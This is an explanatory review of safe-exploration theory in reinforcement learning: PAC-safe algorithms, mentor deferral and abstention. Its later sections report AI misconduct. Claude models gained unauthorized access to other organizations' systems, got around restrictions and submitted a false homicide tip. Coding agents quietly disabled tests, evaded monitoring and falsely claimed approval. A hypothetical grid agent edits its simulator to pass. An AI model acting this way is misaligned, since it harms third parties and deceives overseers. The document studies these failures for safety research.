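Finally, the agent might build a successor that lacks the safeguard. A mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem rules this out only if no mentor has built such a successor before, and if a program short enough for the chosen L can recognize the actions that create one.

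## The view that an agent should act only where safety is shown with high probability

An agent that defers in unfamiliar situations needs a mentor who is always available. Without one, it can start in a small region that the designer knows to be safe, such as a flat patch of ground for a rover. It then enters new areas only when its data show they are very probably safe too.

People often learn dangerous skills this way. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice learning to fly a remote-controlled helicopter. The novice first spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, then puts it back down. For a long time afterwards, the novice flies so low that the helicopter would land safely if the engine were turned off.

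The main advantage of this approach is that the agent is safe while it learns. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, point out that most existing guarantees cover only the finished policy or limit violations only on average. Neither kind helps if a single violation would wreck a rover. The designer also doesn't have to assume that there are no traps. The drawback is that the agent's performance is compared only with that of the best policy it can reach safely.

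The approach has had some use in medicine. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes a clinical test in which an algorithm of this kind chose patterns of spinal cord stimulation to help tetraplegic patients grip. Bad patterns are often painful and can set back rehabilitation. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials.

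### What PAC-safe means

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, state the guarantee precisely for finite MDPs. The agent knows the rewards, and a negative reward marks an action as dangerous. But it doesn't know where its actions lead, so an action that looks harmless may make a dangerous one unavoidable later. A tightrope walker who has lost balance, for example, can no longer avoid hitting the ground. The designer gives the agent an initial set of safe actions, and the agent can move around freely using only these.

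An algorithm is PAC-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it meets two conditions:

- The agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs.
- The agent's value is more than ε below that of the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps. The limit must be a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ, the horizon 1/(1 − γ), the time needed to travel between states, and 1/τ, where τ is the smallest non-zero probability of any transition.

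A single δ covers the whole run, which is much stricter than a limit on the risk at each step.

The best safe policy may take an action only if the agent can then return to the initial set with certainty, without doing anything dangerous on the way. This rules out states the agent can't leave, even good ones. In the Heaven or Hell problem with a waiting action worth 1/2 per step, the agent can't leave Heaven or Hell, so the best safe policy is to wait forever. This satisfies the guarantee but earns half the reward the agent could have had.

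### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel's older definition is less strict, because the return doesn't have to be certain. A policy is safe at level p if an agent recalled at a random time can return home with probability at least p. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

They show that some simpler definitions fail, such as requiring only that a way home exist in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose a one-way door leads to a room with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit. There is always a way home, but an agent that doesn't know which exit is which has only a 50% chance of taking it.

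The designer also cannot just list the safe states, because safety depends on how often the agent visits them. If a rover has a 1% chance of breaking down each time it crosses a patch of loose sand, it can make at most ten crossings at a safety level of 90%, including those on the way home.

Planning with an average of the possible environments is also unsafe. Suppose the wall of a crater is equally likely to be climbable or not. In the averaged model, each attempt to climb out succeeds half the time, so at least one of ten attempts almost always succeeds. In reality, either every attempt succeeds or none does, so an agent that enters the crater has a 50% chance of being trapped there.

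Finding all the policies that satisfy the correct definition is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this using 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3SAT problem gives a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" and asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. They turn each clause into a row of three gates, and the agent must pass through one gate in every row to get home. A gate lets the agent through only if its condition is true, and the agent considers all assignments equally likely. An agent that has left home therefore has some chance of returning if and only if the clauses can all be true at once, so a method that could identify the safe policies at every level could also solve 3SAT.

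The problem is difficult because the gates are linked. An agent that plans to use a gate requiring A to be true can't also rely on one requiring A to be false.

Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that a computer can run efficiently. They plan with the average environment but subtract a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. The resulting estimate of the agent's chance of returning is never higher than the true chance, so every policy that passes the test is safe, though some safe policies fail it. In one small grid world, the test overestimated the risk of a move by a factor of two.

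They tried this on a simulated rover, using terrain data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the fall in the entropy of its height map.

| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
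| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so caution and exploration don't always conflict. But among the rovers with a safety requirement, the one that learned the most was allowed a 30% chance of never getting home.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) note in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that the 98% safety level applies to each round of planning, not to the run as a whole. If each new plan carried the full 2% risk allowed, the rover would have less than a 50% chance of getting through 35 plans safely.

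### Extending the safe region

Turchetta and colleagues' own algorithm, SafeMDP, has a guarantee that covers the whole run. The agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state has a safety value, such as how gentle the slope is, which must stay above a threshold. The agent can take noisy measurements of this value in the states it visits. The margin is how far the safety value is above the threshold. The key assumption is that the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between states.

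For example, suppose the states are points on a line and L is 1. The agent knows that the margin at point 0 is 0.5. The margin can't fall below zero within half a unit, so the agent knows, without visiting them, that all points up to 0.5 are safe. It goes to 0.5 and measures a margin of 0.3, which extends the safe region to 0.8. If the margin at 0.8 is 0.12, the region grows to 0.92.

Now suppose the points between 1 and 1.4 are unsafe. The agent's steps get shorter as the margin shrinks, so it gets closer to 1 but never passes it. If its measurements are accurate only to within 0.05, it stops where the margin is still about 0.05. The point 1.5 might be safe and give ten times the reward, but the agent will never learn this.

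SafeMDP also checks that the agent can reach a new state from the safe region and return through safe states. It visits the state with the most uncertain safety value among those whose measurement might extend the safe region. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and that after a finite number of measurements it has found every state it could reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy. No algorithm with the same information could safely find more. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the end of such a process as an equilibrium, in which the safe region can't grow and the agent's model can't become more certain.

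In a test on Martian terrain, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could reach safely and stayed out of a crater. An explorer that ignored the need to return got stuck, and one that ignored the safety threshold attempted an unsafe move.

However, the test used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorem's. At measurement 525, with δ = 5%, the theorem's intervals extend more than 480 standard deviations in each direction, even if the term for the information in the data is set to just 1. Turchetta and colleagues used about 1.4 standard deviations, and aimed for safety at each step instead of over the whole run. The experiment therefore suggests that the method is useful, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

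### What lies beyond the gap

The loss from the unsafe gap depends on how the agent moves. A rover has to drive through the gap to reach point 1.5, so no safe policy could get there, even with a perfect map. If the points are instead settings of a robot's controller, an engineer who knew that setting 1.5 was safe could select it directly, but a learner that extends its safe region step by step would never discover that it is safe.

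*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem for some robots. Its algorithm first learns which physical positions a backup controller can recover from. It then tries settings outside the safe region and switches to the backup before the robot reaches a position it might not recover from. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the algorithm finds the best safe setting anywhere. They tested it on a pendulum attached to a rotating arm.

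Switching to a backup works only if the danger develops slowly enough for the backup to take over. A robot that begins to wobble can switch controllers, but a doctor can't take back a drug that a patient has already absorbed.

### Whether anyone knows how smooth the world is

The shortcut in the SafeMDP experiment is common. SafeMDP is based on SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning settings safely. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the valid confidence bounds with rules of thumb, which invalidates the safety guarantee. They also show that this can be fixed, because newer bounds are tight enough to use in practice.

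The smoothness assumption is harder to fix. The valid bounds require an upper limit on the safety function's "RKHS norm", which roughly measures how irregular the function is. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers can't currently derive such a limit from what they usually know about a machine. Simulations in the paper show that a wrong limit can lead to safety violations. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe propose an algorithm whose safety depends only on limits for L and the measurement noise. An engineer might get the limit for L from physics or from an accurate simulator.

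*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) counters that L is also unknown and about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe.

In the example of the line, setting L too low is dangerous immediately. If the margin can fall by 2 per unit and the agent assumes 1, it treats all points up to 0.5 as safe, though those beyond 0.25 may not be. Setting L too high only slows the agent down. With L = 5, its first step is 0.1 instead of 0.5. A designer can therefore err on the high side, but measurements alone can't prove that the value is high enough, because the margin might drop sharply between two measured points.

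Some dangers also give no warning. The slope of the ground usually increases before it becomes too steep, but in a minefield the last safe step looks just like the others. An agent there can't measure how close it is to danger, so it can't use this method to extend its safe region.

Murali and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, also relies on a known L. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm is safe at every step, and its policy is within ε of the best safe policy after a finite exploration phase. It estimates each state's margin by averaging measurements within a radius λ, and the proof requires ε to be larger than 2Lλ/(1 − γ). In their experiments, L was 0.08 and λ was 1, so the guarantee allows a loss of at least 0.16 per step.

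In a test on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, where a sixth of the squares were too steep, an older method entered an unsafe square once and CoLSAFE-MDP never did. But the value L = 0.08 was carried over from an earlier test on an artificial grid. The guarantee therefore applies to the Martian terrain only if the ground takes at least seven squares to steepen from flat to the 29-degree limit, which is questionable near a crater.

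### Learning from safe analogies

SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP both assume that the result of each action is known in advance. Roderick and colleagues drop this assumption and allow actions to have random effects. Their agent learns about an action that might be dangerous by practicing a similar one in a safe place, as a tightrope walker might practice on a rope a few feet off the ground. The designer has to tell the agent which actions are analogous and how much their effects can differ.

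The agent, called ASE, first works out an optimistic plan for earning reward. It follows the plan only if it has established that every action it might take along the way is safe. Otherwise, it takes the safe actions that are most informative about the uncertain parts of the plan. It therefore avoids exploring safe areas that are irrelevant to its goal.

Roderick and colleagues prove that ASE is PAC-safe under five assumptions:

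- The agent starts with a set of safe actions and can move freely within it.
- It can also move freely within the full set of safe actions.
- It can travel between any two states in a safe region within a reasonable time, with probability at least 1/2.
- It knows a positive lower limit τ on the probability of any transition that can happen at all.
- Whenever the agent could safely extend its region, each unfamiliar action on the way back has a close enough analogue inside the region.

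The agent needs τ to rule out rare disasters. If τ is 1%, then 459 trials without a given result are enough to exclude it with 99% confidence. If the result's probability could be arbitrarily small, no number of trials would be enough.

The last assumption is the most demanding, because the designer must supply suitable analogies for places that nobody has explored. Roderick and colleagues argue that the assumption is necessary, since the best safe policy might use any part of the safe set and the agent must be able to follow that policy there.

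The bound on the number of bad steps is very large. With 100 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 1%, τ = 10% and a travel time of 10 steps, it is about 4 quadrillion steps if we ignore constants, or 140 years at a million steps per second. Roderick and colleagues say they didn't try to make the bound tight, and ASE learned much faster in their experiments.

The experiments used two simulated worlds. In one, the agent jumped between islands surrounded by dangerous squares, and in the other it ran and jumped across platforms. ASE never reached an unsafe state in either. Three ordinary learning algorithms did, even though they could use the same analogies, and the table shows how many unsafe states each reached on average.

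| Algorithm | Islands | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |

Versions of R-Max and ε-greedy restricted to the established safe set also avoided every unsafe state, but they took many more poor actions than ASE. The safety therefore came from the safe set and the analogies, while ASE's planning made learning faster. The experiments don't show what would happen if the analogies were wrong.

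### When the agent doesn't know what can follow an action

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) studies agents that must satisfy a safety constraint at every step, not just on average. It argues that no safe algorithm can have sublinear regret unless the algorithm knows beforehand which states can follow each action, though it doesn't need to know their probabilities.

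An agent running a power grid can take its usual action, which earns a reward of 1/2, or a new one, which earns 1. The new action might be harmless, or it might cause a blackout 1% of the time. An agent that treats a blackout as possible never uses the new action. If the action is harmless, the agent loses 1/2 each time, so its regret grows linearly. An agent that treats a blackout as impossible keeps using the new action, and if it is wrong, it has a 63% chance of causing at least one blackout in 100 uses.

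ASE is consistent with this because it can also use analogies to determine which states can follow an action. Shi and colleagues' argument applies to agents without such a source of information.

The algorithm LSVI-NEW is given the possible next states and one complete plan whose safety values are known. It works backward from the end of each episode and accepts an action only if the action satisfies the constraint and leads only to states from which the agent can stay safe. With high probability, the agent satisfies the constraint at every step of every episode.

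Its regret over K episodes of H steps is at most of order

d · H³ · √(d · K)/Δ,

where d is the number of features that describe a transition. Δ is the smallest margin by which the known plan satisfies the constraint at any step, minus an allowance for differences between possible next states. As with conservative bandits, the agent needs some margin to explore. Shi and colleagues prove that in the worst case every safe algorithm has a regret of at least H/(24Δ²) if the run is long enough. For 10 steps per episode and Δ = 0.01, that is about 4,200 points.

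The theorem also assumes that similar safe choices lead to similar rewards and similar later choices. Every episode begins from the same starting state, a reset that many real agents don't have.

### Abstaining without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut replace the initial safe region with the abstention option described earlier, which lets the agent abstain instead of committing to an existing policy. Each input is a point in space, and its distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing is beneficial at the origin, and L again limits how fast the reward for committing changes with distance.

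The first theorem shows that a single careless step can make expected regret infinite. Suppose an input lies at distance 2 with probability 1/2, at distance 4 with probability 1/4, at distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The average distance is infinite because each possibility adds 1 to it. If the payoff for committing is 1 − L times the distance, an agent that always commits at the first step has infinite expected regret. Its expected regret is still infinite if it first abstains for a fixed number of steps, or commits only with some fixed probability. Standard bandit algorithms fail here because they begin by trying every action.

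The second theorem is that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every input in a run of T steps lies at distance T. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, for example, even the most cautious agent has a worst-case expected regret of at least 499.5.

For inputs that come independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does better:

1. It defines a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T, and always abstains outside it.
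2. It divides the region into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions.
3. It commits on inputs in a cube and keeps track of the average reward. Once the average is so low that neither noise nor variation within the cube could explain it, the agent abstains in that cube from then on.

Its expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(ln T),

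where σ measures the noise and P(ln T) is the probability that an input is at least ln T from the origin. For any fixed distribution, this is sublinear.

The second term is what the agent loses by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. With the doubling distances above, the agent abstains on at least 12.5% of inputs in a run of a million steps, and on at least 6.25% in a run of a trillion. The first term is larger in practice. If we set L + σ² to 1 and ignore constants, it falls below T only after about 24 million steps in one dimension, 10²⁰ in two and 10³⁹ in three.

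This agent isn't PAC-safe. Inside the trusted region, it commits until it has evidence of harm, while SafeMDP requires evidence of safety first. With L = 1 and a million steps, the region has a radius of about 13.8, so a single commitment can lose almost 14 points. The region also grows with the planned length of the run, because a longer run can make up for larger losses. By contrast, Plaut and colleagues' agent, which asks a mentor, becomes more careful when it plans a longer run.

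Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable, since a long enough run can outweigh any loss. They suggest studying traps next. The agent must also know L and the noise level beforehand, and it must always be able to abstain safely, which an autopilot in mid-flight can't do.

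## Can agents recognize unfamiliar situations, and are mentors safe?

When an input is too unfamiliar, Liaw and Plaut's agent abstains, and Plaut and colleagues' agent asks a mentor. Both proofs assume that the agent can measure unfamiliarity without error. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, however long the run lasts. If these assumptions fail for a real system, the guarantees don't cover it, and its designer has less reason to prefer a mentor to a prior or a baseline.

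### Plaut's case for caution

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that many safety failures come from differences between training and use. Developers are unlikely to release a system they have seen misbehave in training, so if it misbehaves later, its situation has probably changed. For example, networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Plaut allows for exceptions, such as faults too rare to show up in training, or harm that several agents cause together though each is safe alone.

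More varied training helps, but it cannot cover every situation, and the world keeps changing after training ends. Training also cannot guarantee that a system will always generalize correctly. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in the way. Its training data do not determine whether breaking the vase is bad, good or neutral. People could check every action beforehand, but there would soon be too few people to do so, and an AI system that did the checking could misjudge the same situations.

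Plaut therefore wants the agent itself to notice when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing. Researchers have extensively studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs, but mostly for tasks like image classification, where a program gives an answer and doesn't act on it.

### Asking for help in a video game

Early experiments on this idea dealt with goal misgeneralization, where an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. Researchers demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a game in which the player jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran skillfully to the right wall.

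Plaut and several collaborators gave such an agent the option of asking a mentor, first in 2024 and then in a revised experiment in 2026. In the 2026 version, once the agent asks, the mentor takes over for the rest of the level. They compared a baseline that asks at random at the start of a level with several rules for when to ask.

Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks for help when it gives no action a high probability. Under the other, it asks at random, with a fixed probability q at every step. With q = 1%, the agent has a 39% chance of having asked after 50 steps and a 95% chance after 300, so it mostly gets help on levels where it has wandered for a long time. More sophisticated detectors did no better than the random baseline, including one that measures disagreement among separately trained networks and others that draw a boundary around the training data.

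One of the two best rules doesn't detect anything, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use existing detectors. The rule has the agent ask for help after 300 steps, and Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, the agent would usually ask too late.

### Letting language models quit

The probability a language model gives to its own answer may serve as a warning signal. In 2025, Plaut and two collaborators tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models fine-tuned for chat, the probabilities are poorly calibrated, which means that answers with a probability of 90% are not right 90% of the time. More capable chat models are no better calibrated. But the probabilities still help separate right answers from wrong ones, especially in more capable models.

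Suppose a model gave a probability of 0.9 to all its right answers and 0.8 to all its wrong ones. It would be badly calibrated, but a designer could catch every error by making it ask for help whenever the probability is below 0.85. The designer needs examples of the model's errors to find that cutoff, and a cutoff that works for exam questions may not work for an agent that moves files or money.

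In 2025, Plaut and three collaborators tested agents with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. They ran 12 models on every task under three sets of instructions: the standard ones, the standard ones plus permission to quit at any time, and the standard ones plus a requirement to quit in certain situations, such as when the agent couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model graded each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

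| Added instruction | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The Gemini, Claude and GPT models gained more safety than the Llama and Qwen models, improving by 0.64 on average, though some of them also lost more helpfulness.

A few lines of text made the agents noticeably safer with almost no loss of helpfulness. Plaut acknowledges that the option to quit may not have been responsible, because a general reminder to be careful might have worked as well. An agent can hardly ever rule out negative consequences, so models that took the stricter instruction literally would have quit nearly every task. Since helpfulness barely fell, they probably applied it loosely, unless the grader was lenient about quitting. Applying it loosely is sensible, but it leaves the threshold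 for caution to the model's own judgment, which the theorems don't rely on.

Average scores are also the wrong measure for catastrophes. If 40% of tasks improve by one point, the average rises by 0.40 points, even if the agent still empties the wrong bank account in one task in 1,000. A test with 144 tasks has an 87% chance of containing no such error.

Agents may also behave differently in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks with warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it the test's purpose changed its score substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was true and in the other when it was false.

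The ToolEmu results may therefore understate how careful the models are in real work. They may also overstate the benefit of the option to quit, because telling a model to quit in risky situations strongly hints at what the test measures.

### Why similar situations can differ in danger

A neural network converts each situation into a list of numbers, and a detector of unfamiliar situations can measure the distance between these lists. But a network mainly learns the distinctions that help with its training task. If the coin is always next to the right-hand wall in the training levels, training does little to make the network represent the coin's position separately from the wall's. Two levels that differ only in where the coin is may then produce nearly the same numbers, while a harmless change of background color may change the numbers a lot.

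Local generalization could be false if the network gives two different situations identical numbers. The distance between them is then zero, so L times the distance is also zero, and the assumption requires that copying the mentor's action from one situation to the other add no risk. But if the mentor would brake in one and accelerate in the other, and the wrong choice causes a crash, no value of L makes the assumption true.

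Near misses make L large even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose a mentor steers past a parked truck with 2 cm to spare. On a street that is 2 cm narrower, the same steering hits the truck. The risk goes from 0 to 1 over 2 cm, so L must be at least 0.5 per centimeter. To add at most 0.1% to its risk, an agent can then rely only on examples within 0.002 cm of its present situation, so in practice it would have to ask the mentor every time.

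Plaut agrees that near misses are a problem for smoothness assumptions and would like to see a model in which agents learn from near misses. Plaut's general defense is the same as for the spots on an X-ray, that a suitable encoding would put the two streets far apart. Plaut considers it an open question whether standard detectors in effect measure distance in such an encoding. They don't seem to, at least in CoinRun.

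Sometimes a task looks familiar even though the situation is dangerously different. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. A detector that compared these instructions with those of earlier tests would have found nothing new. The models also ran without the safeguards included in Anthropic's released products.

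Anthropic then ran two newer models in a simulated copy of one of these cases. They took harmful actions much less often than the original model, though still at rates that concerned the company. Anthropic reports that the models took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right about that, so the test doesn't show how they would act if they mistook a real system for a simulation. An agent that defers only in unfamiliar situations would be unsafe if it made that mistake.

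### What Claude did when something was in its way

An agent may also recognize a restriction and carry on regardless. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes several kinds of unintended action by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
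- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used URL shorteners to evade limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, though some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic is changing its training to make this less likely.

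In one July test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip about seeing someone who matched "the description", though the page contained none. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

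This supports the argument for deferring in new situations, because a list of prohibited actions covers only what its author thought of. An agent that had to ask before contacting any police force for the first time, as Golden Handcuffs would with a large enough L, wouldn't have needed a rule about forms.

The incidents are good evidence that a current model doesn't reliably stop by default when it meets an obstacle, but they are little evidence of how well an agent built to defer would work. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm always tests whether a situation is familiar before the agent acts, and the agent can't skip the test to finish a task. Nothing in the reports suggests that Claude had such a test. The reports also don't show how often Claude fails to stop, because Anthropic selected cases in which something went wrong and didn't count how often Claude met an obstacle and stopped.

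Still, that fixed step is hard to build into a language model. A developer can train or instruct the model to defer, but this tendency competes with its tendency to complete the task. The developer can instead put the check in separate software, for example a program that holds every form until a person approves it. But that works only for actions the developer can list, so it has the same problem as the Philadelphia test.

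*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. A better detector of unfamiliar situations wouldn't have stopped these agents, because they had already recognized the problem.

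### Doubts about human mentors

Even an agent that always asks at the right time needs a mentor who can answer. Suppose a coding agent rewrites 40,000 lines of a company's software overnight and asks whether to install the new version. The mentor may not understand the new code well enough to choose safely, and reading it could take weeks. The agent's summary may be wrong. In some of Zhang's sessions, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

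This problem is smaller for an agent that imitates its mentor. Plaut and colleagues' agent chooses the mentor's action on nearly every step, so it seldom reaches a state the mentor wouldn't have reached. Kosoy's agent is supposed to outperform its advisor, so it may reach states the advisor has never seen. Kosoy's theorem assumes that the advisor acts safely in those states too.

Mentors also get tired. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor follows a fixed policy that always gives the same answer in the same state. A doctor who answers differently at the end of a night shift violates this assumption. A designer could make the mentor's hours on duty part of the state, but with each extra dimension, the agent's questions take longer to become rare. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it doesn't cover the mentor's own mistakes. If the agent stores a tired doctor's wrong answer,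 it may repeat it in every similar case.

Delay is a problem even with an alert mentor. A car at 100 km/h travels about 140 meters in the five seconds that a person might need to understand what is happening. An agent that relies on a mentor therefore often needs a known safe action, such as braking, to take while it waits.

Finally, there may be too few mentors. Imagine 1,000 agents that each take a step every ten seconds and ask on 1% of steps. That makes 60 questions a minute, so if each takes a minute to answer, 60 people have to be on duty. If the agents ask on only 0.01% of steps, one person is enough on average. But questions may come in bursts. If unexpected fog makes all 1,000 agents ask that one person at once, the last agent waits more than 16 hours for an answer.

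Agents that share their data can reduce this load, since one answer about the fog may be enough for all of them. Sharing helps less when the agents meet different situations. If Plaut and colleagues' bound also held for agents that share data, 1,000 agents in a ten-dimensional world might still ask about 730 times as many questions as one agent.

Plaut replies that, at least in high-stakes applications, developers shouldn't deploy agents that nobody can even partially supervise. Plaut also thinks commercial pressure may lead them to do it anyway, which is partly why Plaut studies abstention without a mentor.

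### Why one safe action may be enough

The best answer to the doubts about mentors is that the theorems assume less about them than it seems. A mentor who demonstrates an action only has to know one safe action in the present state, whereas a supervisor who approves or vetoes an agent's proposals must recognize every dangerous proposal. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 possible actions are disastrous, the mentor doesn't need to know which 50, as long as the action they choose isn't among them.

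In many situations, that action is easy to find. The engineer who can't judge the 40,000 new lines can keep the old version running. Someone at Anthropic who knew nothing about the homicide could have told Claude to leave the form blank. A tired or hurried person is also more likely to make that choice correctly than to spot a subtle flaw in a complicated plan.

The reply is weaker when every option carries a risk. A surgical robot that meets unexpected bleeding can't safely stop, and a mentor who doesn't understand the cause may not know any safe action. An agent halfway through moving a bank's records to a new system faces the same problem if going on and going back could both destroy data. An agent could avoid some of these states by asking before it starts a process it can't safely interrupt, but only if it recognizes such a process in advance.

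Knowing one safe action also isn't enough to make the agent useful. A mentor who answers "stop" to every question is safe, but an agent that learns from those answers will also stop. Its regret against the mentor is close to zero because the mentor achieves nothing either. Kosoy's agent can do better than a mediocre advisor, but only if the advisor sometimes takes an optimal action. The mentor can therefore be ignorant of most dangers, as long as someone knows how to do the task.

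### Measuring errors in familiar situations

Knowing the rate of serious errors in situations that agents classed as familiar would do much to settle whether they can recognize unfamiliar situations well enough. Evaluators could have an agent label each situation before it acts, then check a random sample of the ones it labeled familiar. They would also have to report how often it asked for help, since an agent that calls everything unfamiliar makes no errors of this kind. None of the studies above measured this error rate. Zhang's figures come closest because they describe real use, but they don't separate familiar situations from unfamiliar ones.

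The rate of catastrophic errors has to be very low. Suppose an agent will take a million steps in familiar situations, and its designer accepts a 1% chance of a catastrophe over all of them. The rate must then be at most about one error in 100 million steps. To show this with 95% confidence, evaluators would have to check about 300 million independent steps and find no catastrophic error. They could check fewer if they counted near misses and knew how many occur for each catastrophe, but that ratio may change when the agent enters a new environment.

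People can't check so many steps by hand, and automated searches can miss things. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three of the four intrusions. It later found the fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, which turned up no other cases as serious. That search was large enough in principle, but the transcripts weren't a sample of situations that an agent had classed as familiar.

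Evaluators may also learn of an error too late to help anyone. The Philadelphia police found out about the July tip in October, when Anthropic told them.

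## What the guarantees are worth for AI alignment

If agents could recognize every unfamiliar situation and a competent mentor always answered in time, the guarantees would hold, but a cautious agent might still earn less reward than it could. The lost reward may not matter, because nobody knows how to write down a reward that captures everything people want. If the stated reward is wrong, the policy that maximizes it can be catastrophic.

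### When the optimal policy is the dangerous one

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and the equipment shuts itself down. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, and it edits the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes increase both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

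This agent has zero regret, the usual measure of performance, because no policy earns more of the stated reward. An agent that leaves the thresholds alone has high regret. Once someone notices the problem, they can revise the utility to rule out changes to the thresholds, but Marklund and colleagues point out that there are too many possible failures to exclude them all in advance.

They also prove a theorem about how much a designer would have to specify. The agent in their model knows exactly how its environment works and maximizes a stated reward that only approximates the designer's true one. Both rewards are "consequentialist", which here means that they depend only on the outcome (everything the agent will go on to observe) and not on how the agent brought it about.

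One definition of catastrophe compares two kinds of ignorant agent. A robot that runs on an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The designer sets a safety threshold between the values of these two results, and anything below it counts as a catastrophe, even if someone could repair it later.

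To stay above the threshold, the stated reward must contain at least

D/p

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the chance that an agent trying to bring about a particular outcome would succeed, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. D is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, roughly in proportion to the number of bits it takes to pick one out. The bound is divided by p because most safe outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the agent needs a long list of alternatives.

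In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0). Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, and each outcome is attainable in one environment in a billion. D is then about 9 bits, so the designer must supply at least 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes, which is a lot to write by hand but not much for a training set.

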